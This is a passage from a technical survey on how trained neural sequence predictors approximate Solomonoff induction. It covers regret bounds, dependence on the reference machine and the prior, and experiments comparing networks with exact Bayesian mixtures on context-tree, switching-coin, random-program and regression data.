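The regret after $n$ symbols is then at most $\log_2(1/c_n)$. If this bound grows more slowly than $n$, the expected excess loss per symbol goes to zero. If $c_n$ shrinks no faster than a power of $n$, the average excess also goes to zero with probability one. The coin formula satisfies this condition for every coin, with $c_n = 1/(n+1)$.

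Convergence of the average does not imply convergence at each step. Suppose a predictor gives every symbol of a deterministic binary sequence probability 1, except at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives probability 1/2. It loses only 19 bits over the first million symbols, but these errors never stop. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any factor $c_n$ that goes to zero, however slowly, some predictor satisfies the condition without converging at each step. If $c_n$ shrinks exponentially, even the average may fail to converge. For example, a predictor that always gives both symbols probability 1/2 satisfies the condition with $c_n = 2^{-n}$ for every binary source, but it never learns from the data.

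### A context window of 1,000 tosses

A fixed context window puts a predictor in this last group. Suppose a network estimates a coin's bias $p$ as well as it can from the last 1,000 tosses. The share of heads in the window has a variance of $p(1-p)/1000$. For small errors, the excess log loss is the squared error divided by $2p(1-p)\ln 2$. The bias cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{2 \times 1000 \times \ln 2} \approx 0.00072 \text{ bits per toss}.$$

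After 1,000 tosses, the coin formula has about the same excess loss per toss as the window predictor, but the formula's excess then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ while the window predictor's does not shrink. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the window predictor's total loss is about 720 bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the bias, and the formula's is about 9 bits higher. The window predictor's estimate keeps fluctuating, typically 1.6 percentage points from the true probability, so the predictor does not merge even weakly with the true distribution.

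This hardly matters for the next toss, since 0.00072 bits is tiny compared with the one bit that any predictor must lose on a fair coin, but it does matter for events that depend on many tosses. Suppose a two-headed coin has filled the window with heads. The predicted probability of another head is then 1001/1002, so the predicted probability of 10,000 more heads is about 0.005%. It stays that low even after a million heads, when the full formula would give 99%.

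The problem also arises when there are only two sources. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.50 or 0.51, with equal prior weight. The exact mixture's regret never exceeds one bit, and its predictions merge with those of the true coin. But 1,000 tosses give little evidence about which coin is being tossed, so a Bayesian who sees only a window of that length has a regret of about 65 bits over a million tosses of the fair coin.

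More memory solves the problem for any given sequence length, but any fixed amount eventually runs out as the sequence grows. The coin formula needs only two counts, which take about 40 bits of memory for a million tosses. A recurrent network could store these counts without keeping the tosses.

### Constant error and finite precision

Any constant excess per symbol adds up without limit, as it does with a fixed window. Feder and Urbanke measured an excess of about 0.002 bits per symbol in their best transformers, which would total about 2,000 bits after a million symbols if it continued. Estimating a coin's bias from only the last 360 or so tosses gives about the same excess per toss.

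Rounding has a similar effect. Suppose a network stores its probabilities as multiples of $2^{-16}$, and a source prints only zeros. The highest probability below one that the network can give to a 0 is $1 - 2^{-16}$, which results in a loss of 22 bits per million symbols. Rounding up to one removes this loss but makes the loss infinite if a 1 ever appears. Solomonoff's mixture avoids both outcomes because the probability it gives to a 1 can become as small as necessary without reaching zero. Number formats used in practice space their values unevenly, which changes the smallest positive probability but does not remove it.

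More generally, a network with frozen weights, fixed precision and a fixed window has only finitely many possible inputs, and so only finitely many possible predictions. If a coin's true bias is not among them, the error never falls below some positive minimum. But there are usually so many possible predictions that this minimum is negligible compared with the noise from estimating the bias from only the flips in the window.

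### Neth's dilemma

In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that two standard defenses of Solomonoff induction cannot be used together. Defenders answer the objection that its predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine by saying that all universal mixtures eventually agree, and the objection that nobody can compute it by saying that computable approximations exist. Neth's reason, which Sterkenburg also notes, is that finite approximations need not agree in the limit.

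Universal mixtures agree because each dominates the other. Computable approximations may not dominate each other. Each gives zero probability to its own diagonal sequence, but one may give positive probability to the other's. If it does, it is not absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and by Ryabko's result their disagreement may approach the maximum.

This can happen even when two approximations use the same machine. Suppose one truncated mixture allows programs a million steps per symbol and another allows a trillion. A program in the second mixture prints random-looking bits at a billion steps each, and no program within the smaller limit can predict them. As these bits arrive, the probability that the program's output will continue forever approaches 1 under the second mixture but stays at zero under the first.

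A defender of Solomonoff induction who relies on approximation therefore needs another justification for the choice of machine and limits, and one who relies on convergence has to accept that the method is uncomputable. The argument is sound, but it shows only that approximations can disagree, not that they always do.

Some guarantees can be too weak to help. Li and Teng consider a predictor trained on the universal mixture of one machine and tested on sources weighted by another. If the length of a source's shortest program never differs by more than $c$ bits between the machines, no source is more than $4^c$ times as common in the test as in training. With $c = 10$ and a gap of 0.01 bits, their bound on the extra average squared error is about 7,900. The bound would be even weaker for two ordinary programming languages, because translating between them takes far more than ten bits.

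### Replies to the dilemma

One could reply that the uncomputable mixture is still the reasoner's real prior, and the approximations are only tools for reporting its probabilities. This would avoid the dilemma if a physical system could have an uncomputable prior. But a trained network seems unlikely to have one, since its weights determine everything it predicts.

Another option is to average the competing approximations. Ryabko and Hutter note that averaging preserves absolute continuity, so an equal mixture of two approximations merges with every source that either of them merges with. Its regret against each is at most one bit. This removes the need to choose between two given predictors, but a diagonal sequence can still be constructed on which the average fails, and someone still has to choose which predictors to average.

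The most useful reply is to require agreement only within a shared bounded class. If two mixtures give positive weight to the same sources, each mixture dominates every source in the other, and the two merge on data from any of those sources, even if their weights differ greatly. Merging is also possible when the sources are not identical. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando proves that if every sequence that is random relative to one computable prior is also random relative to a second, then the second merges with the first. This holds under all the main definitions of randomness except one weak one.

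This reply gives up universality, because the two reasoners must already share assumptions about the data that go beyond computability. They may both be wrong about any sequence that those assumptions exclude. This matters little to subjective Bayesians, who hold that a prior expresses substantive assumptions. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, argue for computable probability theory as a model of realistic reasoners' beliefs. On that view, a computable prior can be a reasonable starting point even if it does not approximate a universal one.

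Trained networks agree in a weaker sense, which follows from Li and Teng's average-case bound. Suppose two networks trained on the same mixture each have a gap of at most $\eta$ over the training horizon. Measured as the square root of total squared error, each is within $\sqrt{\eta\ln 2}$ of the mixture, so they are within $2\sqrt{\eta\ln 2}$ of each other. The total squared difference between their predictions is therefore at most $4\eta\ln 2$ on average, or 0.028 for $\eta = 0.01$. This agreement comes from the shared training distribution and does not depend on the reference machine used to describe it.

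The bound on disagreement is also looser for rare sources. For a source with weight $w$, it becomes $4\eta\ln 2/w$, which is 0.44 when $w = 1/16$ and about 29,000 when $w = 2^{-20}$. The larger bound would allow the two networks to disagree completely for about 14,500 symbols.

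## Failures that come from the choice and form of the prior

Two networks trained on the same mixture roughly agree because they share a prior, but that prior may be bad. Theorists have found several defects in Solomonoff's prior, and only some carry over to a network. The prior leaves some probability unassigned, but a network avoids this defect because its outputs are normalised. The prior also depends on an arbitrary reference machine. A network depends on its training distribution in the same way, and approximation makes this dependence much more harmful.

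### Missing probability

Programs that stall, running forever without printing another symbol, leave part of the universal prior's probability unassigned. On a computable sequence, this shortfall shrinks to zero. The programs that ever stall have a total weight of at most one, so the weight of those that stall at each step approaches zero, while the program that prints the sequence keeps its weight.

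Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found sequences on which the shortfall persists. In these sequences, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. They compare this to classification, where the images may follow no simple rule but the label after each image does. Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies if the odd bits are coin tosses, because a computable source then generates the whole sequence, but it may not apply if they are truly arbitrary, because there may be no such source.

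For some choices of odd bits, Solomonoff's prior never becomes certain of the copies. The proof builds such a sequence from strings after which most programs stall:

1. Pick a number $n$ and start with an empty string. Whenever the prior turns out to give one of the two possible extensions a probability above $2^{-n}$, append the other bit. Each step discards at least $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the process must end.
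2. At the end, the two extensions of the finished string $z$ have a combined probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. But $z$ itself is fairly probable, because a program can rebuild it from $n$ alone. For $n = 100$, the prior gives $z$ about $2^{-13}$, up to a constant factor, and gives its extensions at most $2^{-99}$. Nearly all the programs that print $z$ then stall.
3. Join many such strings with growing $n$, and write every bit twice. Any program that stalls after a bit of the original sequence has a counterpart that stalls between that bit and its copy. The probability of the copy therefore keeps dropping below one by at least a fixed amount.

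The wrong bit's probability still goes to zero, so the prior's best guess is eventually always right. Normalising the prior, by dividing each bit's probability by the sum of the two, fixes the remaining problem. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised prior's probability for the predictable bits converges to one in any sequence where a program can compute which bits are predictable and what they will be. They give no rate of convergence. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* shows that the normalised prior is never smaller than the original and converges with the same error bound on ordinary data.

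A network's output layer makes its probabilities add up to one, but which prior it learns still depends on how training treats programs that stop early. Grau-Moya and colleagues padded short outputs to full length and ignored the loss on the padding, so the network was trained towards the normalised prior. They point out that using a special padding symbol and including its loss would instead train the network towards the original, unnormalised prior, with the missing probability assigned to that symbol. Anyone who knew that the sequence continued could then drop the symbol and rescale the remaining probabilities.

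Normalised outputs do not guarantee that a network learns the copying pattern, though. A mixture of two equally weighted sources can fail to learn it. One source tosses a coin for each odd bit and copies the result to the next bit, and the other prints 1 at every odd position and tosses a coin for each even bit. On an endless string of ones, both sources give each pair of bits a probability of 1/2, so their weights are equal again after every pair. The mixture therefore gives every copied bit a probability of 2/3, however long the string gets. Its regret against the copying source stays bounded because it gains 0.585 bits at each odd position and loses the same amount at each even one. The full universal prior avoids this failure because it also contains a source that prints only ones. Normalising a network's outputs solves the missing-probability problem, but the theorem about predictable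 bits relies on a universal class of sources, which no network has.

### When a black raven counts against "all ravens are black"

Solomonoff induction eventually becomes certain that all ravens are black if that is true of the source, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that seeing a black raven sometimes lowers its confidence. This violates Nicod's criterion, the principle that seeing an F that is G should always raise confidence that all Fs are Gs.

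Their example uses a prior that puts nearly all its weight on three sequences. Half goes to an endless run of things that are neither black nor ravens, a quarter to endless black ravens, and a quarter to one black raven followed by endless non-black ravens. Confidence that all ravens are black starts at about 75%. Observing a black raven first rules out the first sequence and leaves the other two about equally likely, so confidence falls to about 50%.

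An observation lowers confidence in a claim when it eliminates a larger share of the programs consistent with the claim than of those that will eventually contradict it. Leike and Hutter show that this can happen on every universal machine. Take a computable sequence that never contains a non-black raven and keeps including things other than black ravens. After enough of it, nearly all the weight is on programs that predict it correctly. If a black raven then appears where the sequence has something else, it eliminates these programs. A fixed share of the remaining weight is on programs that later print a non-black raven, so the black raven lowers confidence that all ravens are black.

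The effect is worse when the prior is not normalised, because some of the probability then stays with programs that have stalled. These programs will never print a non-black raven, so they count in favour of the claim that all ravens are black until the next observation eliminates them. On any computable sequence that fits the claim, the probability of the claim therefore falls at infinitely many steps under the unnormalised prior, but at only finitely many under the normalised one.

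Leike and Hutter rightly blame the criterion. The statistician I. J. Good gave a counterexample in 1967. Suppose we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. The first also has 100 black ravens and no other ravens, and the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. A bird picked at random is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it is evidence that a white raven exists. Rejecting the criterion also blocks Hempel's paradox, in which a green apple confirms that all ravens are black because it is a non-black thing that is not a raven. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) goes further and argues that suitable background knowledge can refute any rule of induction.

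A network that matches the mixture of its training sources will also violate the criterion whenever those sources resemble Good's two worlds. Making it satisfy the criterion would raise its log loss.

### Why the reference machine matters on finite data

The invariance theorem is the usual defence of Solomonoff induction's arbitrary choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run another's programs after reading a translation program of fixed length. If $c$ bits are enough for the translation program in either direction, switching machines changes the length of any source's shortest program by at most $c$ bits. The regret bounds therefore also change by at most $c$ bits, however long the data.

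The constant $c$ can be arbitrarily large. If it is ten million bits and the data set has one million, the theorem guarantees nothing useful, since guessing every bit at random would lose only one million bits. Sterkenburg explains that the order of the choices matters. If two machines are fixed first, the difference between the complexities they assign to a growing sequence, divided by its length, goes to zero, but if the sequence is fixed first, the complexities assigned by two machines chosen afterwards can differ by any amount.

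For any finite data set $x$, there is a universal machine that makes Solomonoff induction assign probability close to 1 to the next symbol being 0. This machine prints $x$ followed by endless zeros if its program starts with 0. If the program starts with 100 ones, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. All other programs print nothing. A second machine, built the same way but printing endless ones after $x$, gives the same probability to the next symbol being 1, based on the same data.

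If the next symbol contradicts the program that one of these machines favours, the machine drops that program, and its total log loss is then 100 bits above the ordinary machine's. Some errors last longer. Hutter and Muchnik's counterexample to convergence relied on a semimeasure that is too confident on one particular sequence. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (2020) notes that a universal mixture predicts that sequence badly if it gives such a semimeasure a weight close to one. The paper proposes predicting with the single computable source that best explains the data so far, which keeps the total squared error finite on every random sequence.

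### Priors under which an agent never recovers

The consequences can be much worse for an agent that chooses actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal mixture over environments. Each reward is between 0 and 1, and so is the agent's total, which is a weighted average of the rewards.

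Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$ that one cares to name. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the prior assign the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation can change their relative weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent remains 99% sure that departing from $\pi$ means zero reward forever. Its expected reward for departing is then below 0.01, even if departing would actually earn the maximum reward, so it follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If the task is to guess bits and $\pi$ gets a third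 of them right, AIXI also gets a third right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The dogmatic prior predicts everything the agent sees as well as the ordinary prior does. On those histories $\xi'$ equals $\xi$ times a constant, which cancels in the probability of the next observation. The false belief is only about what would happen after actions the agent never takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's expectations about its own policy still converge to the truth. A pure predictor is in a better position because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so each prediction is tested.

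A second construction, the indifference prior, makes every action look equally good to an agent that cares only about the first $m$ steps. The machine that defines this prior reads $m$ random bits from the start of its program and uses each one to decide whether to flip the agent's action at the corresponding step. The resulting actions are random whatever the agent does, so its choices have no effect on what it expects to observe. This machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. The construction fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

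Requiring short translation programs to and from some standard machine may not rule out such machines. The dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run ordinary programs when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and the translation in the other direction mainly has to describe $\pi$, which may be very simple. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to find a natural one. Müller let machines simulate each other at random, with short translations more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but he proved that none exists.

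### The training distribution takes the machine's place

A source's share of the training data determines its prior weight in a network, as program length does in Solomonoff induction. Choosing the data replaces choosing a universal machine and is just as consequential. A thousandfold change in a source's share changes the exact mixture's regret bound for that source by about ten bits.

Approximation makes the dependence far more costly. In Li and Teng's bound for a network trained on one machine's mixture and tested on another's, a source can become up to $4^c$ times as common. A factor of $2^c$ comes from the program lengths and another from rescaling each set of weights to add up to one. The network's average squared error then exceeds that of the test machine's own mixture by at most an amount of order

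$$c + 4^c\,\eta.$$

An exact mixture has $\eta = 0$ and pays only the first term, as the invariance theorem would suggest. The second term grows exponentially. These are the bounds for a gap of 0.01 bits:

| Difference between machines, $c$ | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 bits | 6.9 | 28 |
| 10 bits | 13.9 | 7,900 |
| 20 bits | 27.7 | 7.6 billion |

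For two real programming languages, $c$ is larger still, so the guarantee has almost no practical value. The bound describes the worst case, and a network may transfer much better than the bound requires. But the standard argument that the choice of machine hardly matters holds only for exact mixtures, so anyone defending a particular network has to argue that its training distribution resembles the sources it will be used to predict.

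### Sampling programs unevenly

Because the choice matters so much, it is worth improving. Most random programs produce uninteresting output. Only about one in 5,000 of those that Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled printed anything but a regular pattern. They therefore asked whether one can draw programs from a distribution $Q$ other than fair coin flips without losing universality.

Their Theorem 9 shows that, under mild conditions, the predictor remains universal when programs are sampled from $Q$ instead of by fair coin flips. $Q$ must be a computable probability measure. It must give every finite opening of a program a positive probability, and the probability of any one program's opening must shrink to zero as the opening gets longer. The proof uses arithmetic coding to convert samples from $Q$ into fair coin flips and back. Running the original machine on programs from $Q$ is therefore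 equivalent to running some other universal machine on coin flips.

The condition on missing probability matters. If $Q$ gives each program of length $\ell$ a weight of $4^{-\ell}$, the resulting predictor does not even learn a fair coin. Infinitely often, it assigns a probability below 1/3 to the symbol that comes up next.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried the idea with a simple model that chooses each instruction based on the previous two. They fitted it to programs whose output they had classed as interesting, and the share of interesting outputs rose from 0.02% to 2.5%. The model's programs print more often than uniformly sampled ones, use fewer loops and mostly avoid pairs of instructions that cancel out. The researchers expected the new data to help but had not yet retrained their networks on it.

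Because a new $Q$ amounts to a new machine, Theorem 9 is reassuring in the same way as the invariance theorem and has the same weakness. It assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and a finite training run can turn out quite differently. The networks in these experiments trained on 64 million sequences, so a source with a weight of one in a million would supply about 64 of them. If a new $Q$ made that source a thousand times rarer, universality in the limit would be unaffected, but the source would probably supply no sequences, and the network would have to predict it without having seen an example.

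### Learning the prior from data

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proposes using data to choose the machine. Ordinary Solomonoff induction predicts one sequence at a time, whereas a language model trains on a large collection of separate documents. One could join the documents into a single sequence, but their order might then suggest patterns that are not there.

Young's method starts with a hyperprior, a set of weights over all universal machines. It then multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that the machine's own prior assigns to each sequence in the data set. Machines that made the data likely therefore gain influence over the prediction of the next sequence, and the order of the data does not matter. Young treats the updated hyperprior as an ideal model of what training does.

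The total excess log loss on the data set is at most $\log_2(1/h)$, where $h$ is the initial weight of the machine that describes the true distribution of sequences. If $h$ is $2^{-1000}$, the method loses at most 1,000 extra bits over the whole data set, or an average of 0.001 bits per sequence for a million sequences. A strange choice of machine therefore does limited damage if the data contradict it, which is an advantage over fixing the machine in advance.

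Hierarchical induction does not remove the arbitrary choice of reference machine. Young proves that it yields the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, so every hyperprior is equivalent to some reference machine. A bad hyperprior can put nearly all its weight on a bad machine, and Young acknowledges that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff induction depends on the machine. Data can correct the weights only where the machines assign the data different probabilities, so two machines that assign the same probability to every training sequence keep their relative weights, even if they would make opposite predictions about a kind of sequence missing from the training data.

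The method is also uncomputable, so it can serve only as a standard of comparison. Training a network on a fixed distribution brings it closer to that distribution's mixture, including the weights the distribution gives its sources. Further training on the same distribution cannot correct those weights.

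## Experiments on networks whose ideal answer is known or bounded

The guarantees for a trained network depend on the size of its approximation gap, which researchers cannot determine from theory alone. To measure it, they need training data whose exact mixture they can compute, which is possible for several families of artificial sequences but not for text from the internet. Large networks trained on these artificial sequences come very close to the exact mixture when the test sequences resemble the training sequences. They do much worse on longer sequences, and in one well-studied case more training moves the network away from the exact answer.

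### Sources built from context trees

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on variable-order Markov sources, which generate bits whose probabilities depend on the preceding bits. The number of preceding bits that matter varies with the context. For example, the next bit might have one probability of being 1 after a 0, a second after 01, and a third after 11. A binary tree describes such rules, with one probability at each leaf.

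Drawing a source starts with a tree that has a single leaf. A fair coin toss decides whether the leaf splits in two, and each new leaf gets its own toss, down to a maximum depth of 24. Each final leaf then gets a coin with a random bias. A tree with $k$ splits has $k+1$ leaves, so drawing it takes $2k+1$ tosses, each with a specific outcome, and its prior weight is $2^{-(2k+1)}$ unless it reaches the maximum depth. The example above has two splits and a weight of 1/32.

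There are far too many trees to average over one by one, but an algorithm called context tree weighting (CTW) computes the exact average. For each context $s$ shorter than the maximum depth, it calculates

$$P(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KT}(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(0s)\,P(1s).$$

The term $\mathrm{KT}(s)$ is the probability that a single coin of unknown bias gives to all the bits that have followed $s$. If $h$ of those $n$ bits are ones, the coin model predicts a 1 next with probability $(h+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, a slight variant of the earlier coin formula. The contexts $0s$ and $1s$ include one earlier bit, so the formula averages the case where the tree stops at $s$ and the case where it splits there. A new bit affects at most 25 contexts, so the exact prediction takes little computation.

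The networks included transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks with memory cells designed to hold information for a long time). Grau-Moya and colleagues built each architecture in three sizes, with two to six layers for the transformers, and trained each version from three random starting points. They scored the networks on 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits. In every architecture, larger networks had lower regret. The largest transformer matched CTW, and the largest LSTM matched it or came very close. Plain recurrent networks and networks with an extra memory tape did worst, and the latter probably never learned to use the tape.

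Because CTW is the exact mixture here, a network that matches its average regret also matches its predictions after nearly all common histories. The two sets of predictions are nearly identical on the sequence that Grau-Moya and colleagues plotted.

### Sources that change without warning

Prediction is harder when the source can change partway through a sequence. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) used sequences generated by tossing a coin and replacing it at unannounced moments with one of a different bias. After a surprising run of heads, the predictor has to weigh the chance that the coin was replaced against the chance that the old coin produced an unusual run.

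They used two priors over the switching times, both of which have fast exact algorithms. In the prior for partition tree weighting (PTW), the sequence switches coins at its midpoint with probability 1/2, then each half switches at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on. The other prior, LIN, allows a switch at any position.

Genewein and colleagues trained each architecture from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 sequences of 256 tosses. The best run of every architecture came close to the exact algorithm, though plain recurrent networks were slightly worse on PTW data. On LIN data, every run of every architecture matched the exact answer almost perfectly. When the coin changed at fixed intervals, the networks learned the timing and did as well as a predictor given the switch times.

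*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports a difference in total regret between the networks and PTW of about 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits, per sequence. This difference is the approximation gap $\eta$, so the value of 0.01 bits in earlier examples is realistic for a small, well-defined problem. The gap can be larger on other such problems. Feder and Urbanke's transformers had a gap equivalent to about half a bit over 256 symbols.

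Genewein and colleagues also tested the networks on segment lengths drawn uniformly from 1 to 256, a distribution that matches neither prior. Networks trained on PTW data did slightly better on these sequences than PTW itself, and those that had fitted PTW most closely were the least robust. When the prior is wrong, an approximation can do better than the exact predictor by accident. Networks trained on LIN data performed about as well as the exact LIN algorithm, so they had also learned its weaknesses.

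### Comparing the computations inside

Mikulik and colleagues compared trained LSTMs with exact solutions on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, each lasting 20 steps. In the gambling tasks, the networks chose between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Several strategies can be optimal there, so the researchers compared the rewards earned instead of the choices made. On all 14 tasks the networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact solutions, although two predictors can agree on every output and still work differently inside.

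The computations of the LSTM and the exact predictor were compared by giving both the same inputs and training a small network to translate the internal states of one into those of the other. The translated states were then tested by checking whether they produced the right output in the other system. Translating LSTM states into the exact predictor's summaries, such as counts of heads and tails, worked well, but the reverse translation sometimes produced clearly wrong outputs.

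Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than prediction requires. The histories heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but an LSTM may store them as different states, and the counts alone don't determine the order of the tosses. Training on log loss doesn't penalize keeping such states separate, as long as each leads to the right prediction.

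Similar internal states are by themselves weak evidence that training produced something close to Bayesian updating. In the gambling tasks, even the states of untrained networks matched the exact summaries fairly well, probably because a large random recurrent network gives every history its own state, and a translator can recover almost any information about the history from that state. The match in outputs is better evidence.

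These guarantees depend only on a network's predictions, so it makes no difference to them how the network computes those predictions. The method may still matter on unfamiliar histories. A predictor that stores only counts automatically makes the same prediction for every ordering of the same tosses, whereas a network that stores the order has to learn to do so.

### Sequences longer than those in training

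CTW and PTW work at any sequence length, so they show what a network should predict beyond the lengths it trained on. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024, using context-tree data, 15 algorithmic tasks such as binary addition, and the output of random programs.

All architectures predicted fairly well up to symbol 256 and deteriorated afterwards. Transformers of every size deteriorated almost immediately after that point, and their predictions were often ten times worse than those of the other architectures. The largest transformer, which was the best network at the training length, was among the worst at four times that length. LSTMs deteriorated least on all three kinds of data.

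*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* suggests that positional encodings are the cause. These signals tell a transformer where each symbol stands in the sequence, and positions after 256 produce signals that did not occur in training. Genewein and colleagues instead used transformers with encodings based on the distance between two symbols. On sequences of up to 4,096 tosses, these transformers got worse but remained reasonably good. The two groups of networks trained on different sources, so the comparison is only suggestive.

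Another cause of the decline is that longer sequences come from a different mixture. Under the PTW prior, a switch is most likely at the midpoint, which is toss 128 in a sequence of 256 and toss 2,048 in a sequence of 4,096. Genewein and colleagues confirmed this by showing that networks trained on sequences of 32 tosses did worse on both shorter and longer ones.

These results are consistent with the Gibbs argument, which does not cover histories longer than those in training. But the convergence theorems concern ever longer sequences, so they imply little about transformers whose predictions become inaccurate beyond the training length.

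### Training on random programs

Context trees and switching coins are narrow classes of sources. To get closer to Solomonoff induction, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs written in a minimal language they built for the purpose. The language has seven instructions. Two move a pointer left or right along a tape of 200 memory cells, each holding one of 17 values. Two raise or lower the number in the current cell, one prints that number, and two mark the start and end of a loop. For example, the program `+[.]` raises the first cell from 0 to 1 and then prints 1 forever.

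Whenever the machine reaches the end of the program, the software adds a randomly chosen instruction and executes it, so every instruction in the finished program has run at least once. A run ends after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. The step limit therefore also keeps programs to at most 1,000 instructions.

As with the context trees, larger networks had lower regret, and all the architectures predicted the next symbol fairly accurately. Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested whether the networks' learning transferred to other data. On the 15 algorithmic tasks, which include reversing a string and sorting, transformers trained only on program output were slightly more accurate than random guessing. After being retrained on a two-symbol version of the language, LSTMs showed the most transfer to context-tree data.

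The exact universal mixture would eventually learn all of these tasks, but that hardly explains a gain within 256 symbols. If the shortest program for a task takes 100 instructions, its weight is $7^{-100}$, less than one in $10^{84}$, so the 64 million training sequences almost certainly included no example of it. The networks more likely learned patterns that many programs share, such as repetition and counting. The gain was also small. It is encouraging evidence of transfer but very limited evidence of universality.

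### Why the distance to Solomonoff induction is unknown

Nobody can compute the full universal mixture, so nobody can directly measure a network's distance from it. The truncated prior behind this training data is computable in principle, but calculating its exact prediction requires adding up the weights of all programs that print the symbols so far. There are about $8 \times 10^{16}$ programs of 20 instructions alone.

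Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore calculated an upper bound on Solomonoff's loss. A program of $\ell$ instructions has weight $7^{-\ell}$, so by dominance the loss on its output is at most $\ell \log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits per instruction. For the four-instruction program `+[.]`, the bound is 11.2 bits. To tighten the bound, they first deleted instructions that had no effect, such as a step left followed by a step right. This often shortened a program by a third.

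Every network's average loss was below this bound. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this an achievement because the bound uses the program that generated the sequence, which the networks never see. But the bound counts only that one program, and many others also print an endless row of ones. The mixture adds up all their weights, so the mixture's true loss may be much lower than 11.2 bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues also call the bound loose.

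A network that beats the bound may still be far from the exact mixture, because both the network's average loss and the bound lie above the mixture's loss by unknown amounts. An upper limit on the gap between the network and the mixture requires a lower bound on the mixture's loss, and the only obvious one is zero, so the gap could be as large as the network's whole loss.

### When more training leads away from the exact answer

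The Gibbs argument assumes that training finds the best predictor. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which training does not find it.

They gave transformers regression problems. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and a target. The target was the sum of the eight numbers, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus noise. The coefficients stayed the same throughout a prompt, and the network had to infer them from the examples. Before training, the researchers drew a list of $M$ sets of coefficients from a normal distribution, and every training prompt used a set from that list.

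Two exact predictors are available for comparison:

- The list predictor averages the sets on the list, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far. It has the lowest possible training loss.
- Ridge regression fits the coefficients directly, with a penalty for large values. It would be the exact answer if every prompt used a fresh set of coefficients from the normal distribution.

The difference matters for new problems. Suppose there is one coefficient and the list contains only 1 and −1. If the true coefficient is 0.5, the list predictor becomes ever more certain that it is 1, the closer of the two, while ridge regression converges to 0.5.

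With up to about 64 sets on the list, the transformers behaved like the list predictor, doing very well on problems from training and poorly on new ones. As the list grew, they moved towards ridge regression, and did so at much shorter list lengths than the list predictor did. For lists of roughly a thousand sets up to a threshold somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, training on more prompts per set made the transformers less like ridge regression. For longer lists, it made them more like ridge regression, even though the list predictor still had a lower training loss.

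One simple explanation is that the networks had not trained long enough. Raventós and colleagues tested this on smaller transformers, whose threshold lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, and found that training four times as long did not move the threshold. With short lists, these transformers came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then turned towards the list predictor. They did not turn towards the list predictor when the lists were above the threshold, even after about a billion prompts, though a still longer run might have changed this.

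The other explanation is that the networks store the list only imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred each set on the list by the amount that worked best on new problems. The transformers still beat a predictor that used the blurred list. Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, lowered the threshold, while enlarging small transformers raised it. With 32 coefficients instead of eight, the threshold rose only to about $2^{16}$.

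Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, which is right if the prior is the list, but the transformers are almost perfectly Bayesian if the prior is the normal distribution from which they drew the list. The training loss depends only on the list, so the Gibbs argument wrongly implies that the trained transformers will behave as if the list were their prior. The argument is still correct about where the minimum of the loss lies, but training does not reach it.

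This departure helps when the training problems are a sample from a wider range that the network will face later, but it hurts when the training problems keep recurring. The total log loss of a predictor given a list of 32,768 coefficient sets exceeds that of a predictor given the right set by at most 15 bits. For a predictor that has to estimate eight arbitrary coefficients, the excess grows by about four bits each time the number of examples doubles. A network that has moved to ridge regression therefore no longer has the bounded regret that the exact mixture guarantees for each training problem.

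### What fills in the predictions that training leaves open

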